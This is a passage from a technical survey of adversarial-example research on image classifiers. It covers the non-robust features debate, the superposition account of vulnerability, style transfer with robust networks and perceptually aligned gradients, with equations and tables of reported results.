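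Yin and colleagues' results support this concern. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made networks much less sensitive to high-frequency noise but more sensitive to the lowest frequencies. They also cite an earlier finding that adversarial training lowered accuracy on images with the most severe loss of contrast from 85.66% to 55.29%. So a network that is robust to perturbations within an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 bound can be more fragile than a standard network when the whole image loses contrast.

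Frequency explains only part of this pattern. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on images with added noise that matched the frequencies of fog. It was 46.3% accurate on images with the heaviest simulated fog, compared with 74.3% for a standard network.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues agree that norm-bounded perturbations are a small part of what models should withstand. They were concerned with the mismatch between models and people, so they see further support in other patterns that help models but that people can't understand. They disagree that the field had already accepted this explanation, since researchers had mostly treated sensitivity to noise as a defect that better models would remove.

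### Style transfer with a robust network

Neural style transfer repaints one picture in the style of another. It adjusts an image's pixels until the image's activations in a trained classifier resemble the first picture's in content and the second's in style. It works well with VGG networks but poorly with ResNets without additional techniques.

In *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, Nakano (2019) noticed that VGG, which works better for style transfer than other networks, had also learned the least from the relabelled images when Ilyas and colleagues compared architectures. VGG might work better because it captures fewer non-robust features. If a network uses many of these features, style transfer can match its activations by adding patterns that mean nothing to people.

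Nakano tested the idea by replacing a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one and keeping the rest of the code the same. The pictures were much better and at first glance looked as good as VGG-19's, although they were noisier and had more visible artifacts. Nakano judged the pictures by eye and picked the best result for each network from a small range of settings.

The experiment shows that robust training helps a ResNet with style transfer, but it doesn't explain why VGG works without such training. Earlier studies had found VGG slightly more robust than ResNet, but AlexNet was more robust still, and it was not known to work well for style transfer. Nakano concluded that robustness may be sufficient but not necessary for good results.

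Engstrom and colleagues followed this up with their own experiments. They found that AlexNet does work if style transfer uses only its early layers. They also found that the choice of network matters much more for matching style than for matching content. Because style matching usually relies on early layers, they measured the robustness of individual layers instead of final predictions:

$$R(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left[\|f(x) - f(z)\|_2\right]}.$$

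Here $f(x)$ is one layer's output for an image $x$, $z$ is a second image, and $S$ is the set of small perturbations permitted. The numerator is the largest change an attacker can cause in that output with a perturbation in $S$, averaged over images. The denominator is the average distance between the outputs for two different images. A low value means that the attacker can typically change the output by only a small fraction of that distance.

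By this measure, the first few layers of VGG and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet. Engstrom and colleagues then used one layer at a time to match style. Every layer of the robust ResNet, including the last, transferred some style, but in VGG and AlexNet only the early, more robust layers did. These results fit Nakano's idea better than the robustness of whole networks does, but they show a correlation among a few networks that also differ in design. *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* later attributed ResNet's difficulty to its residual connections, which let information skip over layers.

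### What the authors conceded and maintained

In their response to the discussion as a whole, Engstrom and colleagues say they did not mean to claim that the dataset alone causes adversarial examples, or that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They accept Nakkiran's constructions as practical evidence that some are.

They call the first point a natural misunderstanding, and the paper's title encouraged it. Ilyas and colleagues kept the title in their revised version, and they still write in the abstract that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed" to non-robust features. They put the qualification in a footnote, with a reference to Nakkiran.

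Ilyas et al. maintain that fixing bugs will not make a network robust unless its training also discourages it from relying on useful non-robust features. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this, since he also found that a network trained on ordinary PGD perturbations learns something about real photographs. None of the experiments measured how much of a standard network's vulnerability comes from useful features and how much from flaws.

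## Later tests of the non-robust feature account

Crawford and colleagues tried to determine whether each adversarial example exploits a predictive pattern in the data or a flaw in one network. They reasoned that networks trained on the same images from different random starting points learn similar patterns but have different flaws. A perturbation that alters a shared pattern should therefore change the other networks' answers too, while one that exploits a flaw should hardly affect them.

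### Sorting adversarial examples

Crawford and colleagues train four more networks with the same design and data as the one under attack, and average their output probabilities to get $\tilde f$. For an image $x$ and its attacked version $x'$, they compute

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x')\right)}{\rho}.$$

The Jensen–Shannon distance, $JS$, is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The denominator ρ is the average distance between ordinary images of the two classes involved. If an attack causes a dog to be classified as a cat, a value of 1 means that the four networks' average output has changed as much as it differs, on average, between ordinary images of dogs and cats. Examples with a value near 0, where the output has hardly changed, are called adversarial bugs.

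The results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, attacked with 100 steps of PGD toward chosen classes, depend strongly on the budget:

| Training | ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks with $JS_\Delta$ below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
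| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, almost every successful attack on the standard network also moved the other networks, as one would expect from the 2019 account, but at 1/255 most did not. An image with a bug within 1/255 also has that bug within 8/255, because the larger budget permits every smaller change. The lower share of bugs at 8/255 therefore reflects which perturbations PGD tends to find, and is little evidence of how many bugs exist. The cut-off of 0.1 is also somewhat arbitrary, since Crawford and colleagues expect the two kinds of perturbation to lie on a continuous spectrum.

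Better evidence for two separate weaknesses comes from sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that keeps the loss low when the network's weights change slightly. It reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%, but it did not make the network's features more robust. The smallest perturbation that altered shared patterns had an average ℓ2 length of 0.38 with or without the method, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

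Bugs are also fragile under image transformations. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured attacked images, as they had the training images. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while examples made with Nakkiran's method for constructing bugs kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time. A defence that removed only these bugs would therefore leave the network open to most of the attacks that PGD finds at larger budgets.

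### The relabelling test on medical images

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* repeated the random-label experiment on five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on each class so that a common diagnosis can't inflate the result. On the tissue slides in PathMNIST, a network trained only on the relabelled images scored 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing. On chest X-rays, it scored 81.6% at detecting pneumonia, only two points below an adversarially trained network.

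The experiment did not include permuted labels, so faint robust cues may have contributed to the PathMNIST score. However, the 2019 control on CIFAR-10 suggests their effect is too small to explain it.

The same study tested standard and robust networks on images with artificial corruptions, including noise, blur, contrast changes and JPEG compression:

| Dataset | Network | Original images | Corrupted images |
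|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Standard | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| PathMNIST | Robust | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | Standard | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | Robust | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Robust networks did better on corrupted images in every dataset except the chest X-rays. Networks trained on non-robust features alone lost accuracy about as steeply as standard networks, and ended only slightly above chance on most datasets. This result goes beyond the 2019 definition of non-robust features, which does not imply that blur or compression will also destroy them.

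The study plausibly attributes the standard networks' performance losses to non-robust features, but adversarial training also changes a network in other ways, such as making its output smoother. Averaging results over types of corruption can also hide exceptions. Yin and colleagues, for example, had found that adversarial training made networks for ordinary photographs worse at handling fog and low contrast. None of the medical networks had trained on corrupted images, and such training might have narrowed the gap.

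### Features under other training objectives

In the relabelling experiments, the network that supplies the non-robust features and the new network that learns from them are both trained with labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether those features remain useful to networks trained without labels. They tried contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion training, which trains it to remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on the resulting representations to measure how much these reveal about the classes.

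Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust training sets by matching the representations of robust and standard networks, much as in 2019. For the non-robust sets they limited each change to an ℓ2 length of 0.5. They then divided each score by the score that the same training objective achieved on the original images. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, the results were:

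| Training objective | Robust set | Non-robust set |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised (with labels) | 88.0% | 64.5% |
| Contrastive | 77.5% | 7.4% |
| Diffusion | 86.1% | 14.1% |

On CIFAR-10 the gap for contrastive learning was smaller, 79.1% against 43.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images so that a network will associate it with a label.

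The comparison is only partly apt, because a planted pattern predicts nothing in untouched photographs, whereas networks trained on non-robust features classify such photographs well above chance. The low scores also have a simpler explanation. The perturbed images still visibly show their original objects, and a network trained without labels is unlikely to represent a faint pattern instead, so this test can fail to detect a feature that is useful in the 2019 sense.

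A reversed version of the experiment avoids that problem. Li and colleagues added the non-robust features of a contrastive network to random noise, so no visible object competed with those features. Contrastive training on these images reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while supervised training reached only 18.7%, even though it had the labels. The predictive patterns a network can use therefore seem to depend on its training objective as well as the data and the architecture.

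Attacks showed the same division, transferring well between three supervised architectures but poorly between training objectives, even when the architecture was the same. The division isn't absolute. A standard contrastive attack lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simplified version that pushed an image's representation away from its original position lowered it to 33.2%. An attack on the classification loss itself lowered it to 0.8%.

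### Robust and non-robust features in the same patterns

Li and colleagues also doubted whether robust features are enough to make a network robust. They trained supervised networks on robustified CIFAR-10 images and attacked them with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was 18.9% for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 12.4% for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. With contrastive training on a robustified set, robust accuracy was 0.2% for the same ℓ∞ budget. They concluded that the data can't be the only source of vulnerability.

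Crawford and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that training on robustified images leaves a network exposed to bugs. But only 9.6% of successful attacks on such a network at 8/255 had a $JS_\Delta$ below 0.1, so most altered patterns that its sister networks shared. They then used this network to robustify images a second time. As with a standard network, the new images looked like the ones they started from and hardly resembled the classes they were labelled with. The network apparently relied on non-robust features, although its training images were supposed to have none that predicted the label.

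Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed a reason why robust and non-robust features are hard to separate. A non-robust feature might respond to something unrelated to the visible object, such as an artifact of how the dataset was assembled, or to a small part of a visible pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose. The texture predicts "dog" because it is part of how a dog looks, but it is small enough for an attacker to alter without changing the dog's overall appearance.

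To test this, Springer and colleagues trained networks on relabelled images so that the networks would learn non-robust features. They then evaluated the networks on robustified images, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature responded to unrelated patterns, the networks should do no better than chance. With permuted labels, they should do worse than chance, because the robust features would mislead them.

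| Training labels | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, robustified | ImageNet-9, original | ImageNet-9, robustified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% |
| Permuted | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% |

The ranges cover robustified sets made with four different robust networks. All the scores are above chance, which is 10% for CIFAR-10 and about 11% for ImageNet-9 if its nine classes are equally common. On CIFAR-10, the scores with permuted labels are only one to four points above chance. The test also assumes that robustified images contain no separate non-robust patterns, which is hard to verify. Leftover patterns could produce the same scores, and could also explain why Crawford and colleagues' network became vulnerable again. Entanglement explains both results without assuming that the filter failed.

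If non-robust features are often fragments of visible patterns, different networks may use different fragments of the same object. Springer and colleagues found that a standard network correctly classified 58.3% of images built from another standard network's representations, and 79.9% of images built from those of a very slightly robust network, trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1/16. Attacks toward a chosen class also transferred far better from such a network than from a standard one. Later reports of stronger transfer from robust models fit this explanation.

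### How superposition could cause adversarial examples

Features may also become fragile because of how a network stores them. Suppose that a layer represents each feature as a direction in its space of activations. A space with $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. A network can store more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works well if features are sparse, meaning that few are active in any one image. The network reads feature $j$ by projecting the activations onto its direction $v_j$, which gives

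$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i),$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations, $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and each direction has length 1. The sum is interference from the other features. It is small when most features are inactive, but an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural images rarely contain.

Consider three features in two dimensions, with directions $v_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_2 = (0, 1)$ and $v_3 = (0.71, 0.71)$. The correct label is whichever feature is strongest in the input, and the network answers with the largest readout. If only one feature is active, the network is always right. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, show that the most efficient attack from class $s$ to class $t$ changes each input in proportion to $v_i^\top(v_t - v_s)$. For an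 attack from class 1 to class 3, these values are −0.29, 0.71 and 0.29. An attack with an ℓ2 length of 0.4 has the following effect:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Original readout | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Attacked input | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Attacked readout | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.99 |

The network now outputs 3, although feature 1 is still by far the strongest in the input. The largest change is to feature 2, which belongs to neither class. This change works because feature 2's direction overlaps with $v_3$ but not with $v_1$. If the three directions were perpendicular, the attacker would need a change of length 0.71 to produce a tie, and features 1 and 3 would then be equally strong in the input.

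The arrangement of the feature directions matters as much as the shortage of dimensions. If the three directions were 120 degrees apart, each readout would equal $1.5a_j$ minus half the sum of all the features. The subtracted term is the same for every class, so the strongest feature would always have the largest readout, and this task would have no adversarial examples despite the superposition.

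### Tests of the superposition account

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first reported the connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in small networks. As features became sparser, the networks stored more of them per dimension, and their vulnerability rose almost in parallel. The paper was tentative about how far this explains adversarial examples in practice, since good theories that did not rely on superposition already existed.

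Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments with networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Vulnerability again increased with the number of features per dimension, apart from a dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, which could confound the comparison. But adversarial training, with the sparsity held fixed, reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the standard network had about twice the average interference of the adversarially trained one.

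No one can measure superposition directly in an image classifier, because its true features are unknown. Gorton and Lewis therefore trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active features. Reconstruction was more accurate for more robust networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. PGD examples also activated 2.8 times as many of these features in the last stage as unmodified images (351 against 126).

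The 2019 account can also explain the better reconstruction. If adversarial training makes a network ignore non-robust features, the network has fewer features to store, and superposition may decrease as a side effect. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness would also change.

Stevinson and colleagues controlled it more directly, using a synthetic task in which each class has its own inputs and the correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. PGD found attacks that closely matched the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 would be the same direction). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

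They also varied how often features occurred together. When the features were independent, networks trained from different starting points arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. Correlating features in pairs raised this to 33%. A pattern of correlations across all the features made the networks arrange them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

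### Where the two accounts differ

The 2019 account and the superposition account both explain why a network can learn from relabelled images. The medical replication is not evidence for one over the other, because its perturbations also come from a trained network.

Transfer does not cleanly separate the two accounts either. In the synthetic task, attacks transfer because networks share an arrangement of features, and the data contain no fragile pattern that predicts the label better than the visible sums do. Crawford and colleagues' measure, $JS_\Delta$, would classify many of these attacks as exploiting features of the data, because they fool separately trained networks. When the features are independent, it would classify most attacks as bugs, although the mechanism is the same. A high $JS_\Delta$ therefore shows that networks share a weakness, but not that the weakness is a useful non-robust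 feature. The poor transfer between training objectives is also compatible with both accounts, since a new objective could change which features a network learns or how it arranges them.

The accounts differ on whether giving a network more dimensions would make it less vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust or brittle, depending on whether its direction interferes with the network's decision. If so, enough dimensions, used well, should remove the vulnerability without any change to the data. In the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, extra dimensions do not help, because the attack changes the evidence itself and even the best possible classifier fails. The synthetic task of Stevinson and colleagues excludes this kind of failure, since an attack counts only if the correct answer stays the same. Each toy problem therefore demonstrates its own mechanism,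 and tests on real images are needed to determine which matters more.

Stevinson and colleagues looked for interference in vision transformers, a newer kind of image classifier, by narrowing the layer just before the output. They used the overlap between the class directions in that layer to predict how an attack would affect classes other than its source and target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten, one per class. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, had a similar effect without a deliberately narrowed layer. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as a stronger penalty reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6.

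Some of this correlation would appear whatever made the network vulnerable, because each class score depends on the pixels through that class's direction, so a perturbation that raises one score will tend to raise others with similar directions. The two-dimensional network was also only 58.7% accurate, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. Attacks still succeeded against the ten-dimensional network, where the class directions barely overlapped, whereas the synthetic task had no adversarial examples once there was a dimension for every class. Interference between classes in the final layer therefore can't be the whole cause. Features could still interfere in earlier layers, which Stevinson and colleagues leave largely to future work. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

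Yin and colleagues' classifiers learned faint high-frequency patterns from ordinary photographs. This is one piece of support for the 2019 account that does not depend on attacking a network. Superposition does not predict that such patterns exist, though it could help explain why a network that uses them is so easy to fool.

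## Input gradients that resemble the object

The input gradient gives the pixel changes that would raise a network's loss fastest. Tsipras and colleagues displayed it as an image for standard and robust networks, only rescaling it and clipping extreme values. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the robust networks traced edges and other visible parts of the object. Researchers had previously needed extra techniques to get anything recognizable from a standard network's gradients.

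Tsipras and colleagues also ran PGD with much larger budgets than they had used in training:

| Dataset | ℓ2 budget in training | ℓ2 budget for the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1 | 40 |

Attacking a standard network produced a noisy version of the original image, while attacking a robust network produced recognizable features of another class, and the result could often pass for a picture of that class. Changes this large can alter what an image shows, so no network could be trained to resist them. The pictures also helped to address a common suspicion that some defences appear robust only because their gradients are useless to an attacker, since gradients that lead to another class are clearly informative.

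Tsipras and colleagues, who called these experiments exploratory, reasoned that adversarial training makes a network ignore small pixel changes that people also ignore, so the features it still uses should be closer to the ones people use. This reasoning explains why a robust network ignores those changes, but not why its input gradients should look like the object. Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez had already seen similar effects on digits and letters after penalizing large input gradients, which suggests that adversarial training is not the only cause.

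### Measuring the resemblance

Input gradients that people see as relevant to the object are now called perceptually aligned. Most studies have judged alignment by eye. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) still did so in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, because there are countless good ways to make an image look more like a given class, so there is no single correct gradient to compare with. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) also relies on visual inspection. It reports that more robust face classifiers generally have more recognizable gradients, and that the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers trace the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of the face.

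Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, replaced the eye with a number. Ideally they would have compared a network's gradient with that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, but nobody has access to one for photographs. They used a diffusion model instead, which is trained to remove noise from images. If $D(x,\sigma)$ is the model's cleaned-up version of an image $x$ with noise of size σ, then

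$$\nabla_x \log p(x,\sigma) = \frac{D(x,\sigma) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

is the direction of change that most increases the image's probability under the noisy data distribution. This direction is called the score. Srinivas and colleagues compared gradients with scores using LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on AlexNet's activations that earlier work had found to match human judgement well.

On CIFAR-10, for several kinds of robust training, the similarity rose with the strength of training, then fell when training was so strong that accuracy dropped steeply. On full-size ImageNet photographs, the similarity rose with robustness across the available models, and on a 64-pixel version it also fell in excessively robust ones. Robustness therefore goes with aligned gradients only up to a point. The measure uses the score in place of the ideal gradient and AlexNet in place of a human observer,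 so it is repeatable but indirect.

### A mismatch between two distances

Ilyas and colleagues explain the alignment with a model that has one cloud of data per class. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input follows a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance Σ. The covariance describes how far the inputs of a class spread in each direction. A classifier that has learned both parameters outputs

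$$\mathrm{sgn}\left(x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu\right),$$

so its input gradient points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ or directly opposite.

This model is vulnerable because the attacker's budget and the classifier use different measures of distance. The budget uses Euclidean distance, which treats all directions alike. The classifier implicitly uses Mahalanobis distance, which divides a change in each direction by the natural spread of the data in that direction. A change that is small in Euclidean distance can therefore be large in Mahalanobis distance if it lies in a direction where the data hardly vary.

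Suppose the class means are ±(1, 0.1) and the variances are 1 and 0.01. Each coordinate's mean is one standard deviation from zero, so either coordinate alone would classify 84% of inputs correctly. To use both, the classifier gives them weights of 1 and 10. Its gradient therefore points almost entirely along the second coordinate, about 79° from the line between the class means, which runs almost entirely along the first. Following the gradient changes the classifier's answer quickly but hardly brings the input closer to a typical member of the other class.

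Theorem 1 quantifies the vulnerability of such a classifier. The attacker may make a change of any size but pays a penalty for its length, at a rate $C$. In $d$ dimensions, the attack increases the loss by

$$\mathrm{tr}\left[\left(I + (C\Sigma - I)^{-1}\right)^2\right] - d.$$

With $C$ = 200, this comes to 3.01 in the example. If both variances were 0.505, which keeps their total the same, it would be only 0.04. The theorem proves that equal variances always give the lowest value for a given total, because the two distances then differ only in scale. (The loss here measures how badly the normal distributions fit the attacked inputs, not how many the classifier gets wrong.)

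Theorem 2 describes what adversarial training learns. The mean stays the same, but the covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2},$$

where λ is very large for tiny budgets and smaller for larger ones. As λ grows without limit, $\Sigma_r$ returns to Σ. A smaller λ raises the variance in every direction, and the proportional increase is largest where the true variance is small. With an illustrative value of λ = 1, the variances of 1 and 0.01 become 2.62 and 1.11, and the second coordinate loses most of its influence:

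| Classifier | Ratio of weights | Angle to the line between the means | Standard accuracy | Accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 : 10 | 79° | 92% | 50% |
| Robust, λ = 1 | 1 : 0.24 | 8° | 85% | 79% |

The second coordinate is a useful, non-robust feature, and the robust classifier gives up nearly all the accuracy this feature could add. The adjustment that makes the classifier robust also turns its gradient toward the other class.

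Theorem 3 states the change in angle as a worst case over all class means. The means in the example are the worst ones for the standard classifier. For the robust classifier, the worst means would give an angle of about 24°. Other means can make the difference much smaller, and if they lie exactly along one coordinate, both gradients point in the right direction.

These results are for a slightly relaxed version of the robust problem. The relaxation becomes exact as the number of dimensions grows, so the two-dimensional figures are only illustrative. The linear classifier is a more serious limit, because its gradient has the same direction for every input. The model can explain why following a robust gradient leads toward another class, but not why the gradient traces the outline of the object in a particular image.

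### Sensitivity on and off the image manifold

Srinivas and colleagues offer an explanation that applies to each image separately. It uses the idea of an image manifold, where natural images lie. Some directions of change from an image stay along the manifold, such as a slight change in lighting or in the angle of a dog's head. Most other directions lead off the manifold and make the image look less natural.

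They take one of the network's outputs, $f$, and add random noise $u$ to an image. If $u_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the noise that points off the manifold, the network has relative off-manifold robustness ρ when

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u) - f(x))^2\right]} \le \rho.$$

A low ρ means that little of the network's response to noise comes from the off-manifold part. They define the alignment of the gradient in a similar way:

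$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x) - P\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2} \le \rho,$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along the manifold.

Their first theorem is that the two conditions are equivalent for very small Gaussian noise $u$. In that case the output changes by $\nabla f \cdot u$, whose average square is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. For off-manifold noise, only the off-manifold part of the gradient affects this change. Both ratios therefore equal the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from its off-manifold part. In the Gaussian example, if the first coordinate stands in for the manifold, this share is 99% for the standard classifier and 5% for the robust one. For larger noise, the equivalence also requires the manifold to be fairly flat.

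The theorem is almost an identity, so it mainly changes the question to why robust training should reduce sensitivity more off the manifold than along it, even though its penalties apply equally in all directions. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the rest of the training objective explains the difference. A network that tells cats from dogs has to change its output along the manifold between them, so penalizing this sensitivity conflicts with accuracy, while off-manifold sensitivity can be removed without reducing accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is not a rigorous proof.

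The argument predicts the experimental results. The experiments used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate the manifold's directions around CIFAR-10 images. They then measured how much random noise along and off the manifold changed the outputs of ResNet-18 networks. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive off the manifold than along it. Stronger training steadily lowered off-manifold sensitivity and at first barely changed sensitivity along the manifold. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and so did accuracy. Gradients most resembled the diffusion model's scores at intermediate training strengths, where networks were still accurate but had become less sensitive off the manifold.

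Natural-looking directions are not enough, because a change to the background can look natural too. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which does not. In a set of birds photographed against unrelated backgrounds, the bird is the signal. They prove that the Bayes-optimal classifier's gradient lies entirely in the signal, and hypothesize that people see a gradient as aligned exactly when it lies there. To test robust networks, they added the letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor. Both standard and robust networks tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, but the difference was much larger in the robust network. The division is not always meaningful, since a whole MNIST digit is signal, and with many varied classes the background can also help predict the label.

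Srinivas and colleagues expect the Bayes-optimal classifier to have a meaningful-looking gradient. This seems to contradict the Gaussian model, where the standard classifier is Bayes-optimal but its gradient is badly aligned. Part of the explanation is that they define the optimal classifier for slightly noisy images, since probabilities off the manifold would otherwise be zero or undefined. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the Gaussian example raises the variances to 2 and 1.01, and the best classifier for these noisy inputs has a gradient only about 5° from the line between the means. The noise obscures the small but informative second coordinate, much as adversarial training suppresses it.

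The two accounts still differ on what robust training removes. If photographs contain faint predictive patterns, as the relabelling experiments indicate, those patterns vary along the manifold, and ignoring them should reduce accuracy. Removing sensitivity that lies off the manifold should not reduce it. Standard networks may well have both kinds of sensitivity, and an autoencoder that blurs fine detail could make one look like the other.

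Salvatore and colleagues give a further reason for caution. They compared the main directions in which natural images vary with the main directions of variation among inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. The overlap was no greater than chance for standard networks and only slightly greater for the most robust ones. This doesn't contradict the results of Srinivas and colleagues, who examined gradients at real photographs. A network can have sensible gradients at those photographs and still confidently assign a huge variety of unnatural images to a class.

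### Aligned gradients without strong adversarial training

If robustness itself produces aligned gradients, other ways of making a network robust should produce them too. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested randomized smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+u)\right].$$

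The average changes slowly from one image to the next, so it can be proved that no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 length changes the answer. Kaur and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50 that had been trained on noisy ImageNet photographs, then attacked it using PGD with perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 40. As with an adversarially trained network, the altered images took on visible features of the target class. Adding more noise makes a smoothed network more robust but less accurate. It also tended to produce one coherent object in the altered image, rather than the scattered fragments that appeared with less noise.

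Kaur and colleagues judged the images by eye, and averaging may itself make gradients clearer. A smoothed network's gradient is the average of the original network's gradients over noisy copies of the input. Researchers already used this average, called SmoothGrad, to get cleaner pictures from standard networks. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) provides some independent theoretical support by deriving a gradient-alignment objective from how the training loss changes as the noise increases.

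Input gradients also resemble the object in 1-Lipschitz networks, which are built so that their output never changes by more than the input does. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), following these gradients turned one MNIST digit into another, such as a 0 into a 5. Sandoval-Segura (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, found the same effect in networks that label every pixel rather than the whole image, and used their gradients to fill in missing parts of pictures.

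A network also needs surprisingly little robustness. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them with ten steps of PGD:

| Training budget | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
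| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

Even the network trained with a budget of 1/255 had gradients that matched the image well. When Aggarwal and colleagues attacked the networks with a budget of 32/255, the changes made cats look like dogs and frogs look like deer. Yet under attack at the usual budget of 8/255, the weakest of these networks classified fewer than 5% of images correctly, although it had lost no standard accuracy.

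In the same study, Aggarwal and colleagues ran a test that does not depend on how gradients look. They trained networks to name bird species and used the networks' activation maps to draw a box around the bird. A standard network's box overlapped the true box well enough in 60.4% of images. Adversarial training raised this to 77.9% at a budget of 0.5, but only to 69.9% at a budget of 2. Activation maps are not input gradients, but this result also favours mild adversarial training over strong.

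Sandoval-Segura concludes from this study that aligned gradients do not guarantee robustness. That is true for attacks of size 8/255, but against attacks of size 4/255, the network trained at 1/255 is far more robust than a standard one. A small amount of robust training may suppress the faintest patterns, which dominate a standard network's gradient, but leave many others that a stronger attack can use. This would fit Springer and colleagues' finding that images built from a very slightly robust network's representations are much easier for other networks to recognize.

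### Training for the gradient instead

Ganz and colleagues tested the reverse direction by training networks to have aligned gradients without showing them any perturbed images. Their loss is

$$L(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{t}\left[1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x f_t(x),\, g(x,t)\right)\right],$$

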